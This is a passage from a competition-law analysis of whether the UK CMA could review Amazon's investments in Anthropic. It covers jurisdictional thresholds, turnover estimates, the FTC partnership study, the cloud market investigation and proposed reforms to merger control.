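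It is uncertain whether AWS meets the 33% share threshold, because the CMA's published range for its share of cloud infrastructure in 2024 is 30–40%. Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe as CMA concludes UK cloud market* (2025) presents this range as AWS's share of all UK cloud spending, but the CMA's summary applies it only to infrastructure. Adding platform services would lower AWS's share. The CMA's figures also combine the UK with the European Economic Area, while the hybrid test requires a share in the UK or a substantial part of it. AWS's share in the UK alone could be higher or lower.

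Some other points favour the CMA. AWS's share of infrastructure has fallen since 2020, so it was probably at least as high when Amazon invested as in 2024. The CMA could also measure capacity instead of revenue, or choose a narrower category, such as the specialised compute that AI developers use. The category would still have to be relevant to a possible competition concern, so a high share of online retail would presumably not count. Infrastructure fits well because the CMA's main worry about these partnerships was control over inputs such as compute.

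Amazon's deal would probably have met the hybrid test. At Phase 1 the CMA has to believe only that a relevant merger situation exists or may exist, and a range of 30–40% makes it hard to rule out a share of 33%. To establish jurisdiction, the CMA would also have had to decide whether Amazon might have material influence over Anthropic, the question it avoided in 2024.

### Anthropic's UK turnover since 2023

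Anthropic has grown so much that a future deal may not need the hybrid test. The CMA's decisions don't give its UK sales, but its overall revenue allows a rough estimate. The new £100 million turnover threshold is about $126 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in the Google case. Rijo's report on Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 gives an operating loss of $567 million and short-term compute of $5 billion. If the whole $5 billion was a cost in that quarter, Anthropic's revenue must have been at least $4.4 billion, since any other costs would raise that figure.

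If 3% of this revenue came from the UK, roughly the UK's share of the world economy, Anthropic's UK turnover would be about £105 million in three months, more than the threshold for a whole year.

About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through the cloud companies, which complicates this estimate. The CMA looks at whether a company sells to UK customers directly or through intermediaries, and it is unclear how it would treat a British company that uses Claude through Bedrock. Without these sales, the estimate falls to about £59 million a quarter, and the total would still pass £100 million within six months.

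The 3% is an assumption, but the result would be the same if the true share were much lower. At revenue of $4.4 billion a quarter, Anthropic would meet the turnover test with about 0.7% of its revenue coming from the UK, or 1.3% if the CMA ignored sales through the cloud companies. An investment that completed in 2027 would therefore very likely meet the test on Anthropic's 2026 sales, if the investor gained at least material influence.

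It is less clear whether Amazon's April 2026 investment would meet the turnover test, because the relevant year would be 2025, when Anthropic was smaller. If 3% of Anthropic's sales were in the UK, it would have needed worldwide revenue of about $4.2 billion that year to meet the test. If it fell short, the CMA could still have relied on the hybrid test, as long as AWS had at least 33% of a suitable category.

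## Whether merger review suits investments like this one

In May 2024, respondents to the CMA's invitation to comment already disagreed about whether it should be able to use merger review for investments like Amazon's. The civil society coalition wanted a full Phase 1 investigation of Amazon's deal and of Microsoft's deals with Mistral and Inflection, and wanted the CMA to unwind any that proved anticompetitive. Its joint submission appeared as ARTICLE 19's *CMA’s invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements* (2024). The CCIA thought that merger law was the wrong tool for minority investments and that the CMA should use its other powers if it was worried about the market.

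### Whether the deal's structure kept it out of merger control

The coalition argued that large technology companies had designed their deals to get the benefits of acquisitions without the scrutiny. Its evidence included a comment by a partner at Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, who had described Microsoft's deal with Inflection as the new way for the largest companies to make acquisitions, because they get the technology and the team "without FTC scrutiny or approval". The FTC, or Federal Trade Commission, is one of the two US competition authorities. In the UK, however, the CMA found that it could review the deal despite its unusual form.

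The deal's structure didn't decide Amazon's case either, because a purchase of the whole company would also have failed both size tests. The law therefore had a bigger gap than the one the coalition described, since even a full purchase could escape review. The hybrid test has probably closed that gap for buyers as large as Amazon.

Amazon had no votes in Anthropic, which would have mattered if the CMA had gone on to consider Amazon's influence over the company. But the coalition had no direct evidence of why Amazon accepted a stake without votes, and Anthropic had its own reasons to refuse them to an investor that was also its supplier and competitor.

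### Early intervention and the law on anticompetitive agreements

The coalition also argued that preventing dominance is cheaper than undoing it. It cited the US government's case against Google, which was spending more than $20 billion a year on partnerships and exclusive deals to protect its search business. The coalition said Google's monopoly would be difficult and expensive to undo even if the government won.

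The CCIA replied that intervening early means deciding on little evidence, because a merger inquiry into an AI developer has to predict competition in products that may not exist yet. The CMA might block a deal that would have helped competition, for example by giving Anthropic the money to challenge larger developers. The CCIA added that if one or two companies did come to dominate the market, merger control would be unlikely to stop it, and the CMA could regulate those companies later.

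The coalition's historical examples give the CCIA some support, because they suggest that late intervention can work if the remedy is strong enough. In 1956, AT&T settled a US antitrust case by agreeing to stay out of computing and license more than 7,000 patents free of charge. According to research the coalition cites, patenting in the affected fields rose by 25% within five years compared with similar fields. In the UK, British Telecom had to separate its network business, Openreach, from its retail arm and offer rivals the same terms. Both companies had been dominant for decades, and neither remedy came from merger control.

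The coalition feared that large companies would gain control of AI developers and keep them from becoming serious competitors. This has not happened to Anthropic, which now has three large cloud suppliers, a stock market listing and models among the best available. But nobody can observe how Anthropic would have developed with different investors, so its success is only weak evidence that Amazon's terms were harmless.

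The coalition also asked the CMA to consider the Competition Act 1998. Chapter I of the Act prohibits anticompetitive agreements between businesses, and the CMA can apply it to a deal that does not meet the size tests for merger review. The coalition's claim that the deal was exclusive in practice would have been relevant under Chapter I, but it would have been hard to prove because Anthropic was also buying compute from Google.

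Schedule 1 to the 1998 Act exempts an agreement from Chapter I to the extent that it makes two businesses cease to be distinct, although the CMA can withdraw the exemption. If Amazon did gain material influence, part of the deal might therefore have been exempt from Chapter I as well as too small for merger review. The CMA does not appear to have opened a Chapter I case against the companies.

### Whether merger inquiries deter investment

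The CMA starts a conduct investigation with a practice it suspects is harmful, whereas a merger inquiry can cover any deal that may meet the jurisdictional tests, including harmless and beneficial ones. The CCIA argued that some companies will abandon such deals to avoid the cost and delay of an inquiry, and that nobody will then find out what the deals would have achieved. It therefore wanted a clear line between acquiring influence and merely investing. It also warned that delay would reduce the money immediately available to Anthropic, and that the effects could be irreversible in such a fast-moving field.

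The warning about delay did not fit this case, because Amazon had made its second payment 12 days before the CMA sent its enquiry letter. Since notification is voluntary, an investor can pay first and deal with any inquiry afterwards.

The inquiry did not deter Amazon from investing again either. Amazon announced another $4 billion in November 2024, within two months of the decision, and has since committed much more. But Amazon is a poor test of deterrence, because it can easily afford the lawyers, it had strong commercial reasons to want Anthropic as a cloud and chip customer, and the inquiry ended in its favour. It might have been more cautious if the CMA had claimed jurisdiction.

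Amazon's behaviour also can't show how the inquiry affected smaller investors, for whom legal fees and nearly six months of uncertainty could outweigh the expected profit from a deal. The CCIA gave no examples or estimates of abandoned investments, and such investments would be hard to find.

A venture capital firm that invests in a small start-up is unlikely to face merger review. Such a firm usually has no AI products and no large share of any UK market, so it would rarely meet the share of supply test or the hybrid test. It could meet the turnover test, which ignores the investor's size, but only by gaining material influence over a developer that already had substantial UK sales.

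Companies with a large UK market share that want a strategic stake in a developer have the most reason to hesitate, and they are the companies merger control is meant to check. The CCIA's argument is strongest for these companies because they are also among the few that can supply a developer with both money and compute on a large scale. If they hold back, some challengers may not find another such backer.

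### What the US Federal Trade Commission found about the partnerships

The most detailed official evidence on how these partnerships might affect competition comes from the US. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to supply information under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025), covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

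FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, certain revenue-sharing rights, and varying rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud services. The partners also shared resources and information, such as discounted compute and technical data. Staff described many confidential terms only in general, so readers can't always tell which applied to Amazon.

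A headline figure such as $4 billion should be read alongside the spending commitments. If a developer has to spend much of the money on the investor's cloud services, the investor gets it back as revenue and other cloud companies have less chance to compete for the work. Such a deal resembles a large discount on compute in return for a stake and a long-term customer.

Staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to obtain compute and skilled engineers, raise the cost of switching cloud provider, and give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that their competitors lack. The coalition had raised much the same concerns with the CMA.

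FTC staff did not find that any of this harm had occurred or that any company had broken the law. They had good evidence on the contracts but did not measure effects on prices, quality or innovation. The commissioners voted 5–0 to allow publication, but Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the discussion of possible competitive effects. The study shows that the CMA would have had serious questions to investigate at Phase 1, but not what the CMA would have concluded.

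### The cloud investigation and AWS's voluntary changes

The CCIA thought the CMA should address such questions across the whole market. It argued that reviewing more than 90 partnerships one by one would be slow and could favour the developers the CMA didn't investigate. A market investigation collects more evidence and can lead to rules for every company, whether or not it has made a deal. The CCIA said the CMA's cloud investigation, then under way, would be a suitable place to consider AI partnerships.

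That investigation ran from October 2023 to July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft had significant market power. Customers found it hard to switch provider or use several at once, partly because of technical barriers and egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out. Microsoft also charged rival clouds much more for some of its software than it charged its own cloud customers.

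The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving both companies strategic market status (SMS) in cloud services. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can impose binding conduct rules on a company with this status.

The CMA's board chose a different course, as *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) explains. In March 2026 it decided to open a strategic market status (SMS) investigation into Microsoft's business software and to rely on voluntary changes by Amazon and Microsoft in cloud services. Doug Gurr, the CMA's chair and a former head of Amazon's UK business, recused himself from the decision.

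AWS agreed to give UK customers 180 days, up from 90, to move their data out free of charge when they switch providers, and to charge no more than cost for transfers between clouds that a customer uses together. It also agreed to connect its data centres directly to those of Google and Microsoft. Tech Policy Press' *UK cloud regulator opts for voluntary commitments, launches Microsoft investigation* describes the commitments as non-binding. The CMA cannot enforce them, but customers can enforce the terms on data fees because AWS wrote those into its UK contracts.

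Mark Boost, chief executive of the UK cloud company Civo, told ITPro that voluntary arrangements "will not provide real impact" (*Microsoft, Amazon cloud practice changes spark mixed industry reaction*). The CMA's first progress check, in October 2026, was more favourable. AWS and Microsoft had both cut switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to their rivals' (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage users' access across clouds and to move systems between providers. In November it asked cloud developers for evidence on both points (CMA, 2026, *Business software and cloud services*).

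In early December 2026, AWS therefore had no SMS designation and no binding conduct rules. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full SMS investigation of cloud services. Its *Proposed decision* (2026) to designate Microsoft covers business software and does not affect Amazon. The CMA must finalise that decision by 13 February 2027.

More than three years after it began, the cloud investigation has improved terms for ordinary cloud customers but done little about AI partnerships. Cheaper data transfers may help a developer leave AWS, but they don't reduce the cost of adapting its software to different chips. The changes also don't affect an investor's right to be consulted or to hear first about a takeover. The CCIA told the CMA in 2024 that the concerns in the cloud investigation were unlikely to be most relevant to AI services, because AI developers are sophisticated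 customers. That statement weakens the CCIA's case for using the investigation instead of merger review.

The CCIA has also resisted making market investigations easier to use. In 2026 the government proposed letting the CMA impose remedies after showing an adverse effect on consumers, without separately showing one on competition. CCIA (2026) objected that this was "watering down the conditions for the use of intrusive powers". This is consistent with its earlier preference for market investigations, which was based partly on their safeguards, though those safeguards also make the investigations slow.

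### The proposal for closed lists of criteria

In January 2026 the government proposed to make merger control more predictable by limiting what the CMA can consider. Macfarlanes' *Refining The UK Competition Regime* (2026) lists the five factors the CMA could use to assess material influence. The published facts about Amazon's deal compare with them as follows.

| Proposed factor | Amazon's position in 2024 |
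|---|---|
| Shareholdings or voting rights (for example, 15% or more), alone or with other factors | No votes, and notes that could convert only into non-voting shares |
| Board seats or rights to appoint directors | None, according to Amazon |
| Strategic vetoes or voting rights | None in the published text |
| Access to confidential strategic information | Consultation on significant business issues, and first notice of a possible change of control |
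| Commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements | $4 billion in notes, and agreements on compute, distribution and licensing |

Macfarlanes concludes that the CMA "would still have had grounds" to carry out its AI inquiries. Two of the factors on the new list describe the most important parts of Amazon's deal, which supports this view. The list also includes access to confidential information, which is not in the CMA's current guidance, so in that respect it is broader than existing practice.

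For the share of supply test, the CMA would have to choose from a list of measures: value, cost, price, quantity, capacity and number of workers. It could no longer use "some other criterion, of whatever nature", so it might be unable to use measures such as patents. But it could still choose which goods or services to examine. The list would also apply to the hybrid test. Because the list includes capacity, the CMA could still measure AWS's share by the compute AWS operates.

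The CMA supported both lists in its response, the *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, and asked for no additions. It said they matched the aims of its current practice, so it presumably doesn't expect them to restrict it much. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb told the government that the lists were an improvement but should limit the CMA more. UK Private Capital, a trade body for investors, suggested replacing material influence with "decisive influence", a higher standard that other jurisdictions use.

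That change would matter far more than the lists. Amazon's rights in 2024 almost certainly fell short of decisive influence. The CMA would probably have had no power to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI either, since it found that Microsoft did not have de facto control. Investors would gain certainty, but the CMA would lose its main way of reviewing partnerships that don't give the investor control.

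The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in May 2026. *Overhaul of UK CMA's panel system outlined in Competition Reform Bill* (Menon, 2026) reports that the bill would give the CMA's board a role in decisions on in-depth merger cases. It is less clear what will happen to the lists. At the end of October, the consultation page for the Department for Business and Trade's *Refining our competition regime* still stated that officials were analysing the responses. The page also attributes the proposals to the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", so a new government will decide what to do with them, and the CMA's tests remain open-ended for now.

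### The CMA's later practice on AI investments

The CMA does not appear to have opened a public merger inquiry into any later investment in Anthropic. Its March 2025 decision on Microsoft and OpenAI seems to have been its last on a partnership of this kind.

The CMA's mergers intelligence staff may have looked at the later deals and seen no reasonable chance of an in-depth review, in which case they would not normally publish anything. Anthropic's wider choice of suppliers and investors would support that conclusion. Another possible reason is that the CMA has been under pressure to support economic growth since the government gave it a new strategic steer in May 2025. Macfarlanes notes "marked shifts in merger outcomes" that year.

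The thresholds are a less likely explanation now that Anthropic's sales have grown and the hybrid test is in force. It is probably too late to refer Amazon's April 2026 investment, but the CMA could consider whether one of Amazon's remaining payments created a new merger if that payment came with new rights over Anthropic's policy.
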